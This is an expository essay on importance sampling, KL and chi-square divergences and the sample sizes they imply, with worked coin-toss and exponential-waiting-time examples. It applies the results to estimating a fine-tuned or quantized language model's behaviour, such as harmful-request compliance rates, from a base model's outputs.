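# Importance sampling cost, KL divergence, and the warning signs of a drifted model

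## Importance sampling and the measures of distance it depends on

Importance sampling estimates averages under one probability distribution from samples of another. It dates from the early 1950s and was first used to reduce the random error of Monte Carlo estimates, which are averages over random draws (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, *Importance Sampling*, 2015). *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) gives a typical use, estimating the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3 in 100,000. Direct sampling takes around a million draws because nearly all of them land below 4 and contribute nothing. Drawing from a distribution that starts at 4, and then correcting for the change of distribution, gives similar accuracy with ten thousand draws.

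In that problem the analyst picks the sampling distribution. Often, though, the samples already exist and come from a distribution other than the one of interest. A developer may hold thousands of scored outputs from a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to text and generates text by sampling from them. The developer then uses a reward (a numerical score for each output) to select among outputs or train the model further. The original model is the base model, and the output distribution after selection or training is the optimized model. How much can the developer learn about the optimized model from the base model's outputs, and when do those outputs become useless?

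*Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) reports an experiment with changes much milder than reward training. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, with three altered deployments of it, one on a different inference engine (the software that runs the model) and two quantized, meaning they use coarser numerical precision. Kulynych and Asoodeh estimated limits on how often each altered version would comply with harmful requests, using only the original's outputs and the probabilities that both versions assign to them. The limits were fairly narrow for the change of engine, within 5 percentage points of the original's rate on one safety benchmark, but loose for the quantized versions. They suggest treating a wide interval as a sign that the model needs a fresh audit.

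### Weights and the two estimates

The distribution that supplies the samples is the proposal, written q. The distribution whose averages the analyst wants is the target, written p. In the developer's problem the base model is the proposal and the optimized model is the target. Each outcome x has a weight, the target's probability divided by the proposal's:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A weight of 3 means that the target produces x three times as often as the proposal does. To estimate the target's average of some quantity f, such as a harm score, the plain estimate multiplies each sample's score by its weight and averages over the n samples:

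(1/n) × [f(x₁)w(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)w(xₙ)]

The importance sampling estimate is right on average because the proposal's probability cancels. Outcome x turns up with probability q(x) and contributes f(x)p(x)/q(x), so its expected contribution is f(x)p(x), the same as under the target. This requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is, a condition that Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) impose from the start in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. If the base model never produces some output, reweighting its samples cannot recover that output's contribution.

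Setting f equal to 1 everywhere shows that the average weight under the proposal is 1, because the sum of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) is the sum of p(x). This holds for any target that meets the condition, however far it is from the proposal. The average over a finite sample will usually differ from 1, sometimes by a lot.

The self-normalized estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

[f(x₁)w(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)w(xₙ)] / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)]

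Any constant factor in the weights now drops out, so the analyst can work with densities known only up to a constant, as is normal in Bayesian statistics, where the constant is itself a hard integral. The resulting estimate is usually biased, since a ratio of two unbiased estimates is in general biased. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas show that for bounded f the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the typical random error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the bias matters little in large samples.

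### Three outcomes by hand

Suppose a model can give only three outputs, A, B and C, and training has moved probability from the common one to the rare ones.

| Output | Base probability | Optimized probability | Weight | Log weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 3.00 |

The log weight is the natural logarithm of the weight. The average weight under the base model is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1, as it must be.

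We can estimate how often the optimized model gives C from 100 outputs of the base model. If they contain 90 As, 9 Bs and one C, the plain estimate is 20/100 = 0.20, which is exactly right. If they contain 89 As, 9 Bs and two Cs, the plain estimate rises to 0.40, and the self-normalized estimate, which divides by the total weight of 119 instead of 100, is 0.33. If they contain no Cs, which happens about 37% of the time, both estimates are zero.

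For this question, the plain estimate needs about 25 times as many samples from the base model as direct sampling would need from the optimized model. It may still be worth using if the base outputs have already been generated and scored.

The weights also limit how common a property can be in the optimized model's outputs, even if nobody has measured it there. Suppose 1% of base outputs have some flaw. In the worst case, the flaw occurs only in C, the output with the highest weight, and its rate rises to 20%. In the best case, it occurs only within A, and its rate falls to 0.56%. Kulynych and Asoodeh's method estimates the worst case from sampled outputs by sorting them by weight and adding up the weights from the top. Their bound on the method's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, which is 20 here.

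### KL divergence and its two directions

Listing every weight is impossible for a real model, so analysts summarize the distance between the distributions in a single number. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log weight over samples from the target:

KL(target || proposal) = sum of p(x) × log[p(x)/q(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example,

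KL(optimized || base) = 0.50 × (−0.59) + 0.30 × 1.20 + 0.20 × 3.00 = 0.67 nats,

or 0.96 bits. Swapping the roles gives KL(base || optimized), the average over base outputs of the log weight with its sign reversed, and that is only 0.39 nats. The order matters because of C. It adds 0.60 nats to the first sum, where its share is 20%. In the second its share is 1%, and it takes away 0.03.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, under a condition that often holds, the number of samples importance sampling requires is roughly the exponential of KL(target || proposal), with the target first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Its objective typically includes a KL penalty in the same order, KL(model in training || reference model). The reference is usually the model before fine-tuning, according to Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025),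 in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

Base samples are poor for estimating KL(optimized || base). Take the unlucky draw of 91 As and 9 Bs, which misses a fifth of the optimized model's behavior. Averaging the sign-reversed log weights gives 0.43 nats for KL(base || optimized), close to the true 0.39. Estimating KL(optimized || base) from the same draw requires averaging weight times log weight, which gives 0.06 nats instead of 0.67 and makes the two models look close together. The average weight of 0.81 should be a warning, but with 100 samples a shortfall of that size is within one standard error of 1.

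If both models' probabilities are available, a few samples from the optimized model fix this, because averaging the samples' log weights estimates KL(optimized || base) directly.

### Chi-square divergence and Jensen's inequality

The chi-square divergence is the variance of the weight under the proposal. Since the weight has mean 1, its variance is its average square minus 1, so

1 + chi-square = sum of q(x) × w(x)² = sum of p(x)²/q(x).

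In the example this is 0.28 + 1.00 + 4.00 = 5.28, of which C alone supplies 4.

This number sets a limit on the error of the self-normalized estimate. Agapiou and colleagues prove that for any f between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4 × (1 + chi-square)/n. With 1,000 base samples, the limit in the example is 0.021, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. The actual typical error in estimating C's share is about 0.05, so the limit holds but is rather loose. The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic for weighted samples, also depends on chi-square.

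The two divergences obey an inequality that takes three lines to derive. Because q(x)w(x) = p(x), the sum of q(x)w(x)² equals the sum of p(x)w(x). So 1 + chi-square is the average weight under the target, while KL is the average log weight under the target. The logarithm is concave (its graph bends downward), and for such functions Jensen's inequality puts the average of the logarithm at or below the logarithm of the average. Hence KL ≤ log(1 + chi-square), and taking exponentials,

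1 + chi-square ≥ exp(KL).

In the example, 5.28 is indeed above exp(0.67) = 1.95.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only when every outcome the target can produce has the same weight, as happens with filtering. If someone keeps only the outputs that pass a test, and 1 base output in 100 passes, every surviving output has weight 100. The KL is then log 100, or 4.6 nats, and both sides equal 100.

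In the other direction the gap has no limit, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its example pairs a standard normal distribution with a normal proposal of half the variance and considers the upper tail. The same thing happens on the whole line with the standard normal as target: KL(target || proposal) is only 0.15 nats, yet chi-square is infinite. The squared weight grows exactly as quickly as the proposal's density falls, so every interval of a given length adds the same amount to the average squared weight, which is therefore infinite.

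The two measures differ in how they treat rare, very large weights. Chi-square squares the weights, so one outcome can dominate the total. KL takes their logarithm, so a weight of a million counts only twice as much as a weight of a thousand. Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, prefer chi-square because it can be read directly as the variance of the weights, and it is the natural choice for guaranteeing a mean squared error. But choosing the number of samples by chi-square can lead to drawing far more than necessary.

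### From single outcomes to whole texts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these step probabilities, including the probability of stopping at the end. Dividing one model's product by the other's gives a product of ratios, and the logarithm turns that into a sum:

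log weight of the output = sum over tokens of [log p(token | text so far) − log q(token | text so far)]

KL divergence adds up in the same way. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives that, for texts of fixed length, the KL divergence between two models is the expected sum of their next-token KL divergences, with the preceding text drawn from the first model. Later tokens drop out of each position's term because their probabilities sum to 1. Amini and colleagues use a version that covers outputs of any length.

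Small differences therefore add up. A gap of 0.01 nats per token is hard to notice at any one step, but over 512 tokens, the length Kulynych and Asoodeh used, it comes to about 5 nats, and exp(5) is about 150.

If the model in the three-outcome example makes the same choice ten times independently, an output is a string of ten letters, and the two measures grow very differently. KL(optimized || base) is ten times 0.67, or 6.7 nats, and its exponential is about 780. The quantity 1 + chi-square multiplies across independent steps, as Agapiou and colleagues note, and 5.28 to the tenth power is about 17 million. The two numbers differ by a factor of more than 20,000 after ten steps, compared with less than 3 after one. Real tokens depend on one another, so the multiplication is only a guide for chi-square, though the addition is still exact for KL.

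Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two real language models exactly, because the sum runs over infinitely many possible texts. Amini and colleagues estimated it for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning toward positive movie reviews. They gave the tuned model 512 short prompts, drew 4,000 continuations for each and averaged the log weights. Their estimate was 6.76 nats, close to the value in the ten-letter example, and its exponential is about 860.

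They also tried a popular variant that adds a correction to each log weight, equal to the base model's probability divided by the tuned model's, minus 1. The correction averages zero in theory, so it should not change the expected estimate. But the average estimate fell to 6.28, which they attributed to numerical instability, and the standard deviation of single-sample estimates rose from 0.16 to 2.54. They traced the spread to negative reviews that the base model was likely to write but the tuned model almost never wrote, so the raw probability ratio was enormous when one was sampled.

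## Coin tosses and the exponential cost

Each sample is the result of tossing a fair coin 100 times. The target is the same experiment with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this pair to illustrate their theorem, and it is small enough that we can work out nearly everything about it exactly.

The biased coin is 1.4 times as likely as the fair one to give each head and 0.6 times as likely to give each tail. A run of 100 tosses with k heads therefore has weight

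w = 1.4^k × 0.6^(100 − k)

Replacing one tail with a head multiplies the weight by 7/3. A run with 50 heads, the fair coin's most common result, has a weight of about 0.00016. A run with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700. Averaging the log weight over the biased coin's runs gives

KL(target || proposal) = 100 × (0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6) = 8.23 nats,

and exp(8.23) is again about 3,700, because the log weight rises in a straight line with k and the biased coin averages 70 heads. The biased coin gives 70 or more heads in 55% of its runs. The fair coin does so about once in 25,000.

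### The theorem

Let Y be a sample from the target, and let ‖f‖ be the square root of the average of f² under the target. The theorem's upper and lower bounds both apply to the plain estimate.

If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

average of |estimate − true value| ≤ ‖f‖ × [exp(−t/4) + 2 × √P(log w(Y) > KL + t/2)]

If n = exp(KL − t), take f equal to 1 everywhere, so that the true value is 1. Then for any δ between 0 and 1,

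P(estimate ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(log w(Y) ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The number t is a margin, in nats, above or below KL. The terms exp(−t/4) and exp(−t/2) shrink quickly as t grows. The other terms depend on how far a target sample's log weight falls from its average, which is KL. If it typically deviates by s, those terms become small only when t is several times s. So exp(KL plus a few s) samples are enough, and exp(KL minus a few s) are too few. When s is small compared with KL, the logarithms of these two sample sizes are nearly equal, which is why the required size is described as "roughly exp(KL)". The rule fails when the log weights are widely spread, as the next section shows with exponential waiting times.

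The lower bound concerns the probability that the estimate is close to the truth, which a variance calculation cannot determine. An estimate can be close to the truth almost every time and still have an enormous variance if its rare errors are large enough.

A second theorem extends the result to the self-normalized estimate. Let ε be the square root of the bracket in the first bound. With n = exp(KL + t), the error is at least 2‖f‖ε/(1 − ε) with probability at most 2ε. With n = exp(KL − t), the estimate can fail for the function that equals 1 where the log weight is at most KL − t/2 and 0 elsewhere. The function's true average is P(log w(Y) ≤ KL − t/2), but the estimate equals exactly 1 with probability at least 1 − exp(−t/2).

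For the coins, t = 4 gives 69 draws, and the troublesome function marks runs with 67 heads or fewer. The biased coin produces such runs 29% of the time, but all 69 fair-coin draws will almost certainly have 67 heads or fewer. If they do, the self-normalized estimate is 100%.

### Why enough samples suffice

The proof of the upper bound splits the samples at a cut-off weight a = exp(KL + t/2), which is halfway between exp(KL) and n on a logarithmic scale. The estimate itself still uses every sample.

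Consider first the samples with weights up to a. The variance of their contribution to the estimate is at most 1/n times the proposal's average of f²w², taken over those samples. One of the two factors of w is at most a, so this is no more than a/n times the proposal's average of f²w. But averaging f²w under the proposal is the same as averaging f² under the target, which gives ‖f‖². Hence

variance ≤ ‖f‖² × a/n = ‖f‖² × exp(−t/2)

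The average absolute error is never larger than the standard deviation, so this part contributes at most ‖f‖ × exp(−t/4).

Leaving out samples with weights above a adds two further errors. It changes the true value by at most the target's average of |f| over that region, and it changes the estimate by at most the same amount on average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the root mean squares, limits each of these errors to at most ‖f‖ × √P(w(Y) > a). Adding the three errors gives the theorem's bound.

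If f stays between −1 and 1, the square root is unnecessary, because the region contributes at most its own probability to the average of |f|.

### Why fewer samples fail

Let n = exp(KL − t) and set the cut-off at a = exp(KL − t/2), which is larger than n. The proof of the lower bound uses Markov's inequality twice. The inequality states that the chance of a non-negative quantity exceeding a given level is at most its average divided by that level.

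The weight averages 1 under the proposal, so a single draw has a weight above a with probability at most 1/a. The probability that at least one of the n draws has a weight above a is therefore at most n/a = exp(−t/2), so the sample usually contains no such weight.

In that case the estimate of the total comes only from weights up to a. Their expected contribution is P(w(Y) ≤ a), the target's probability of a weight that small, which is well below 1 if most of the target lies above the cut-off. By Markov's inequality, the contribution reaches 1 − δ with probability at most P(w(Y) ≤ a)/(1 − δ). Adding the two probabilities completes the proof.

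The estimate is still right on average, but it is usually too low. The rare samples that contain a huge weight bring the average up to the correct value.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, reaches a similar lower limit by another route. Give each of n samples a share equal to its weight divided by n, so that the shares add up to about 1 when the sampling goes well. The KL divergence of these shares from equal shares is at most log n, reached when one sample holds all the weight, so a sample of size n cannot reflect a divergence much larger than log n. Sanz-Alonso proves that when n is below a threshold slightly smaller than exp(KL), where KL is the true divergence, there is at least a 50% chance that the sample either overestimates the total weight or misestimates the average log weight, by more than the chosen tolerances. The proof assumes nothing about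 the spread of the log weights.

### How sharp the threshold is for coins

The usual way to choose a sample size is to use the variance of the estimate. When f equals 1 everywhere, this variance is chi-square divided by n. For one toss, 1 + chi-square is 0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 = 1.16, so for 100 independent tosses it is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. That many draws only reduce the standard error to about 1, as large as the quantity being estimated.

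| Tosses per sample | KL (nats) | Standard deviation of the log weight (nats) | exp(KL) | 1 + chi-square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.23 | 3.9 | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 82.3 | 12.3 | 5 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁶⁴ |
| 10,000 | 823 | 38.8 | 2 × 10³⁵⁷ | 4 × 10⁶⁴⁴ |

About 60% of the average squared weight at 100 tosses comes from runs with 84 or more heads. The biased coin produces such a run about once in 1,000 tries, and the fair coin about once in 770 billion. With 3,700 draws, the variance formula gives a standard error of 27, but the estimate exceeds 27 only about 3 times in 1,000.

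A sample of 3,700 draws is not enough. Runs with 68 or more heads come up about once in 4,900 fair-coin draws, so a sample of 3,700 has a 47% chance of containing none. The estimate of the total, which should be 1, averages 0.29 when the sample has no such runs and about 1.6 when it has at least one.

The standard deviation of the log weight explains this. At 100 tosses, KL is 8.23 nats and the standard deviation is 3.9 nats, so one standard deviation either side of KL gives a range from 77 draws to about 180,000. From 100 tosses to 10,000, KL grows a hundredfold but the standard deviation grows only tenfold, falling from 47% of KL to 5%. The threshold therefore becomes sharp only for the logarithm of the sample size. Even at 10,000 tosses, one standard deviation multiplies the sample size itself by exp(38.8), or about 10¹⁷.

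*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with an exact condition. For a sequence of increasingly hard problems with a growing sample size n, the estimate divided by its true value converges to 1 if and only if w(Y)/n tends to zero in probability. This means that a sample Y from the target must almost always have a weight that is tiny compared with n. If the log weight has a bell-shaped spread of size s, the margin added to KL in the exponent has to grow faster than s. With only exp(KL + c × s) draws, for any fixed c, some fixed share of the target still has weights above n.

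The condition describes a limit, but the share of the biased coin's runs with weights above n is still informative for 100 tosses. That share is about 46% when n is exp(KL), and it falls to 22% at 100,000 draws, 8% at a million and 1.6% at 10 million. A careful analyst would want millions of draws for 100 tosses, so the variance formula's 2.8 million is not excessive.

The theorem's bounds are also weak here. With 610 million draws (t = 12), the upper bound on the average error is 0.49, whereas the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.07. With nine draws (t = 6), the lower bound shows only that the chance of an estimate above one half is at most 49%. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that they looked for matching error bounds and did not try to find the best ones.

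The KL bound's advantage over the variance formula appears in larger problems. At 10,000 tosses, exp(1,023) draws keep the average error for f = 1 below about 0.14, and with exp(623) draws the estimate has at most about a 1% chance of reaching one half. The variance formula guarantees nothing useful until about exp(1,484) draws, roughly 10²⁰⁰ times as many as exp(1,023). All of these sample sizes are impossible in practice, but the comparison shows that KL divergence, rather than variance, sets the cost as problems grow.

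### Gaussian log weights

When a log weight is the sum of many small, nearly independent terms, its distribution is often close to Gaussian (normal). Suppose that it is exactly Gaussian under the proposal, with variance σ². The average weight must be 1, and the average of the exponential of a Gaussian variable is exp(mean + σ²/2), so the mean log weight under the proposal has to be −σ²/2. Moving to the target multiplies the density at each point by the weight. This leaves the variance unchanged and shifts the mean up by σ², to +σ²/2. Therefore

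KL(target || proposal) = σ²/2

The average squared weight is the average of exp(2 × log weight), which works out as exp(−σ² + 2σ²) = exp(σ²). Hence

1 + chi-square = exp(σ²) = exp(2 × KL)

The variance-based count, 1 + chi-square, is the square of the KL-based count, exp(KL). At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the KL-based count is about 22,000 and the variance-based count is about 485 million.

The caution about coins applies here too. At 10 nats, σ is 4.5, and with 22,000 draws half of the target has weights above n, the number of draws. With the 485 million draws given by the variance formula, 1 + chi-square, that share falls to 1.3%. The formula becomes wasteful only at larger divergences. At 100 nats, σ is 14.1, and exp(128) draws leave about 2% of the target with weights above n, but the formula gives exp(200) draws.

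The squaring rule is also unreliable, because it relies on a Gaussian approximation that is least accurate for the largest weights. For 100 coin tosses, exp(2 × KL) is 14 million, five times the true value of 2.8 million. In the previous section's ten-letter example, it is about 600,000, but the true value is 17 million. The sample sizes given by KL and by the variance also sometimes grow at the same rate and differ only in the constants. This happens in the rare-event problems that Li and colleagues study, where random noise shrinks toward zero.

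When the proposal is a standard normal and the target is the same distribution shifted by m, KL is exactly m²/2 and 1 + chi-square is exactly exp(m²). Sanz-Alonso tabulates his necessary sample sizes for this pair, and at m = 3.5 they are 217 from KL and about 10,000 from chi-square. The chi-square figure is too low. He estimated chi-square by simulation with 100 million samples, but the exact value is about 209,000, which raises the necessary sample size to about 170,000. The simulation probably underestimated chi-square because most of the average squared weight comes from values near 7, and a standard normal variable exceeds 7 only about once in 800 billion draws.

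Physicists met the Gaussian threshold in a different setting. They take a system in equilibrium, disturb it (by moving a piston, say), measure the work done, and repeat. Averaging exp(−work), with work measured in units of the thermal energy, gives the free energy difference between the starting and final conditions. Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2011), in *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, building on earlier calculations, consider Gaussian work values with variance σ² and find an abrupt change at exp(σ²/2) repetitions, which is exp(KL). In the limit of large σ, the estimate is unbiased above that number. Below it, the logarithm of the estimated total falls short of its true value by

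KL × (1 − √(log n / KL))²

A rough argument gives the same formula. The largest of n log weights from the proposal is about −KL + 2√(KL × log n). It reaches +KL, the typical value under the target, when log n equals KL. With fewer samples, the largest weight dominates the sum, so the estimate is roughly that weight divided by n, which is too small. For example, with KL = 100 nats and n = exp(25), about 72 billion draws, the largest weight is around 1 and the estimated total is around one in 72 billion instead of 1.

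*Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* (Jarzynski) shows that the repetitions that matter look like typical runs of the reverse process, played backward. The reverse process is therefore the target, and the KL divergence is the average work it dissipates.

Jarzynski's example is a gas whose container doubles in length as a piston moves out much faster than the particles. Estimating the free energy difference from runs that push the piston in requires a run in which all the particles start in the half that the piston does not cross. Each particle starts there with probability 1/2, so the KL divergence is 0.69 nats per particle. Estimating it from runs that pull the piston out requires a run in which half the particles chase the piston at about twice its speed. For a piston ten times as fast as the typical particle, Jarzynski's formulas give a KL divergence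 of about 299 nats per particle. Both cases use the same two distributions, with proposal and target exchanged.

### The worst-case function

The lower bound uses the average of the constant 1, which is already known. The constant serves as the worst case because its plain estimate is the average weight, which is accurate only if the sample reaches the region where most of the target's probability lies. The self-normalized estimate of a constant is exact after a single draw, so the second theorem uses a function that equals 1 where the weight is small and 0 elsewhere. The theorems show that with far fewer than exp(KL) samples the estimate of some average will be inaccurate, but the estimate of a given average may still be accurate.

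The biased coin has a 2.1% chance of giving 60 heads or fewer. No such run has a weight above 0.79, so the huge weights that ruin the estimate of the total don't enter the calculation. About 2,000 fair-coin draws give a standard error of one tenth of the true value. Reaching the same standard error with the biased coin itself would take about 4,700 draws, because the fair coin produces these runs more often.

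A formula of Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, describes the general pattern for the self-normalized estimate. In large samples its variance is approximately 1/n times the proposal's average of

w² × (f − target's average of f)²

Large weights add little error where f is close to its average. If f and the weights are independent under the proposal, importance sampling needs 1 + chi-square times as many samples as sampling from the target to reach the same accuracy. Neal uses this factor as a rough guide when no particular f has been chosen.

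Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, give sample-size guarantees that depend jointly on the function and the two distributions. For a positive, bounded f, they multiply the target by f and rescale the result into a new probability distribution. The number of samples needed depends on that distribution's coverage, the share of its probability where its weight exceeds a given level. For the runs with 60 heads or fewer, the new weights are the old ones divided by 0.021, and none exceeds 38. In the original target, more than half of the probability lies at weights above 3,000.

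Other functions are harder to estimate than the constant 1. The biased coin gives 84 or more heads with probability 0.001, but the estimate of that probability will be zero in any sample of realistic size. The absolute error is tiny, which is consistent with the theorem, but the estimate is useless. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which matters when the event is a harmful answer from a language model.

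The saving for an easy function can also disappear when the analyst knows the weights only up to a constant. Block and Shetty's guarantee for the self-normalized estimate also requires good coverage of the original target, because the denominator estimates the total weight. In the example of 60 heads or fewer, 3,700 fair-coin draws estimate the numerator well, at about 0.021. But in the 47% of samples where no draw has 68 or more heads, the denominator averages 0.29 instead of 1, so the estimated chance is around 7% instead of 2.1%.

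## Exponential waiting times and the limits of the KL rule

For coin tosses, the log weight bunches more tightly around its average, relative to KL, as the number of tosses grows. Waiting times can behave very differently. Suppose the time until some event follows an exponential distribution, so that the chance of waiting longer than x is exp(−rate × x). The proposal has rate 1 and an average wait of 1. The target has a lower rate a, an average wait of 1/a, and many more long waits. Dividing the target density a × exp(−ax) by the proposal density exp(−x) gives

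w(x) = a × exp((1 − a)x)

The log weight is log a + (1 − a)x, and x averages 1/a under the target, so

KL(target || proposal) = log a + 1/a − 1

A weight exceeds M when the wait exceeds log(M/a)/(1 − a). For M of at least a, the proposal produces such a wait with probability

(M/a)^(−1/(1 − a))

This is a power law. Its shape k is the number for which the chance of exceeding M falls as M^(−1/k), so here k = 1 − a. A larger k means a heavier tail, and only powers of the weight below 1/k have a finite average. (The k-hat diagnostic, which comes later, estimates k from a sample.)

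The average squared weight under the proposal is the integral of a² × exp((1 − 2a)x) over all waiting times x. For a above 1/2, it equals a²/(2a − 1). When a is 1/2 or less, the integrand doesn't shrink as x grows, so the integral is infinite, but KL is finite for every a above zero.

| Target rate a | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Tail shape k | 1 + chi-square | Level M with 1% of the target above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
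| 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.5 | infinite | 50 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.67 | infinite | 3,300 |
| 0.2 | 2.39 | 11 | 0.8 | infinite | 20 million |
| 0.1 | 6.70 | 810 | 0.9 | infinite | 10¹⁷ |

### Eleven draws or ten billion

At a = 0.2, the KL rule suggests about 11 draws. The last column of the table comes from the probability, under the target, that a weight exceeds M. This probability is (M/a)^(−a/(1 − a)), or (5M)^(−1/4) when a = 0.2. It is 37% at M = 11, and halving it requires an M 16 times as large. It falls to 1% only at M = 20 million.

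A similar calculation gives the number of draws needed. The longest of n waits from the proposal is typically around log n, because each wait exceeds log n with probability 1/n. A wait from the target exceeds log n with probability n^(−a), which is 62% for 11 draws, 25% for 1,000, 6% for a million and 1% for 10 billion. A little over a third of samples of n draws contain no wait beyond log n. In those samples, the estimate of the target's total probability, which should be 1, averages 0.42 with 11 draws, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.94 with a million.

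The error therefore shrinks roughly as n^(−0.2), and cutting it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many draws. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rate as n^(k − 1) for k between 0.5 and 1. An earlier version of the paper (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) reports simulations with this family in which convergence slowed continuously as k rose, with no abrupt change at 0.5, where the variance becomes infinite. At a = 1/3, though, the plain estimate still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

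Chatterjee and Diaconis used a = 0.5 to show that importance sampling can work with infinite variance. They needed about 10,000 draws to estimate the target's average wait, which is 2, to within 0.05. The statistician Christian Robert, blogging as Xi'an in *importance sampling with infinite variance*, was not persuaded. He ran the same example 250 times with 100,000 draws each, and in several runs the estimate made huge jumps even late on. When he lowered a to 0.1, the average wait of 10 lay outside the range of his estimates.

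At a = 0.1, 100,000 draws is more than a hundred times exp(KL), so by the KL rule it should be enough. But the longest wait in such a sample is typically around 11.5, and waits longer than that contribute 6.8 of the target's average of 10. Robert also wondered whether every run would keep making unbounded jumps if he waited long enough. It would not, because the weights have a finite average. By the strong law of large numbers, the running estimate therefore converges to the right value with probability 1, though at a = 0.1 this can take far more than 100,000 draws.

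This is consistent with the theorem from the coin-toss section, whose margin has to cover the spread of the log weight. At a = 0.2, the log weight under the target has a standard deviation of 4 nats, while the KL is 2.39. In general, the standard deviation is 1/a − 1 and the KL is 1/a − 1 + log a. Because log a is negative, the standard deviation exceeds the KL at every value of a, so moving the target further away never makes the threshold sharp.

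As a result, the theorem's bounds become very loose. For f = 1 and a = 0.2, the upper bound on the average error falls below 0.1 only at about 2 × 10¹⁸ draws. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the probability that too small a sample produces an estimate of at least one half, but here that bound is above 1 even for a single draw, so it is uninformative.

The KL rule works again if each sample consists of many independent waits. With 100 waits at a = 0.2, KL is 239 nats and the standard deviation of the log weights is 40, so KL gives the logarithm of the required sample size to within perhaps a third. The variance of the weights themselves is still infinite, so the variance formula still can't be used to estimate the sample size.

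### The exact condition for consistency

For a fixed target the estimate always converges, so consistency only matters as a question for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. Beh and colleagues' exact condition for consistency, already applied to coins, is that a target draw's weight divided by n tends to zero. Their proof uses a classical limit theorem for sums of many small independent terms.

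We can trim the estimate by setting aside every draw with a weight above ηn, where η is a small number. The trimmed estimate averages 1 minus the target's share above ηn. Its variance is at most the target's average of w/n over weights up to ηn, which is at most η. If the target's share above ηn vanishes for every η, the trimmed estimate converges to 1. The draws set aside also stop affecting the full estimate, because their expected number is at most that share divided by η. If instead a fixed share of the target stays above ηn, the trimmed estimate averages less than 1, and the limit theorem rules out convergence.

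Consider a sequence of exponential targets whose parameter a shrinks toward zero. With n = exp(c × KL) draws, the share of the target with weights above n tends to exp(−c). Reducing that share to 1% requires c = 4.6, so the exponent must be 4.6 times KL. For coins, it was enough to add a margin to KL that becomes small relative to KL.

Beh and colleagues also prove a cruder result that needs no assumption about spread: the estimate is consistent whenever log n grows faster than KL. They call this result far from sharp, since the estimate usually starts to succeed when log n is close to KL. For shrinking exponential rates, however, the requirement is exactly right, because setting log n to any fixed multiple c of KL leaves a fixed share of the target out of reach.

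### Coverage and integrated coverage

Coverage is the share of the target distribution with weights at or above a given level, and smaller is better. Block and Shetty integrate it over levels from 0 to M and call the result integrated coverage. This equals the average weight under the target after capping every weight at M.

Integrated coverage bounds both the error from leaving out large weights and the sampling error in the rest. Let ε be the target relative error for the estimate of the total. Leaving out weights above M loses a fraction of the total equal to the coverage at M. The average of the remaining weights over n draws has variance at most the integrated coverage up to M divided by n. If M is large enough that integrated coverage divided by M is at most ε, then n = M/ε draws give a variance of at most ε², and so a standard error of at most ε. The fraction left out is also at most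 ε, because coverage falls as the level rises, so its value at M is no larger than its average up to M.

This is Block and Shetty's sufficient sample size, up to constant factors. Their estimator splits the draws into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, which makes a large error unlikely without requiring many more draws. They also construct families of targets for which no estimator can succeed with substantially fewer draws.

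At a = 0.2, integrated coverage divided by M is about 4/3 × (5M)^(−1/4). For ε = 1%, M is 63 million and n is about 6 billion, which agrees with the earlier figure of 10 billion to within a constant factor. For any a below 1/2, n grows as ε^(−1/a), which is ε^(−5) here. When chi-square is finite, integrated coverage is at most 1 + chi-square, and the method gives the familiar sample size of (1 + chi-square)/ε².

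If an analyst knows only the KL divergence, Block and Shetty's guarantee requires many more draws, exp(c × KL/ε)/ε for some constant c. They prove that this form cannot be improved in the worst case. Three pairs of distributions with the same KL of 2.39 nats show why the number of draws has to be so large.

| Pair with KL = 2.39 nats | Draws needed for about 1% error in the total |
| --- | --- |
| A filter that keeps 1 outcome in 11, all with the same weight | 100,000 |
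| Exponential target with a = 0.2 | 10 billion |
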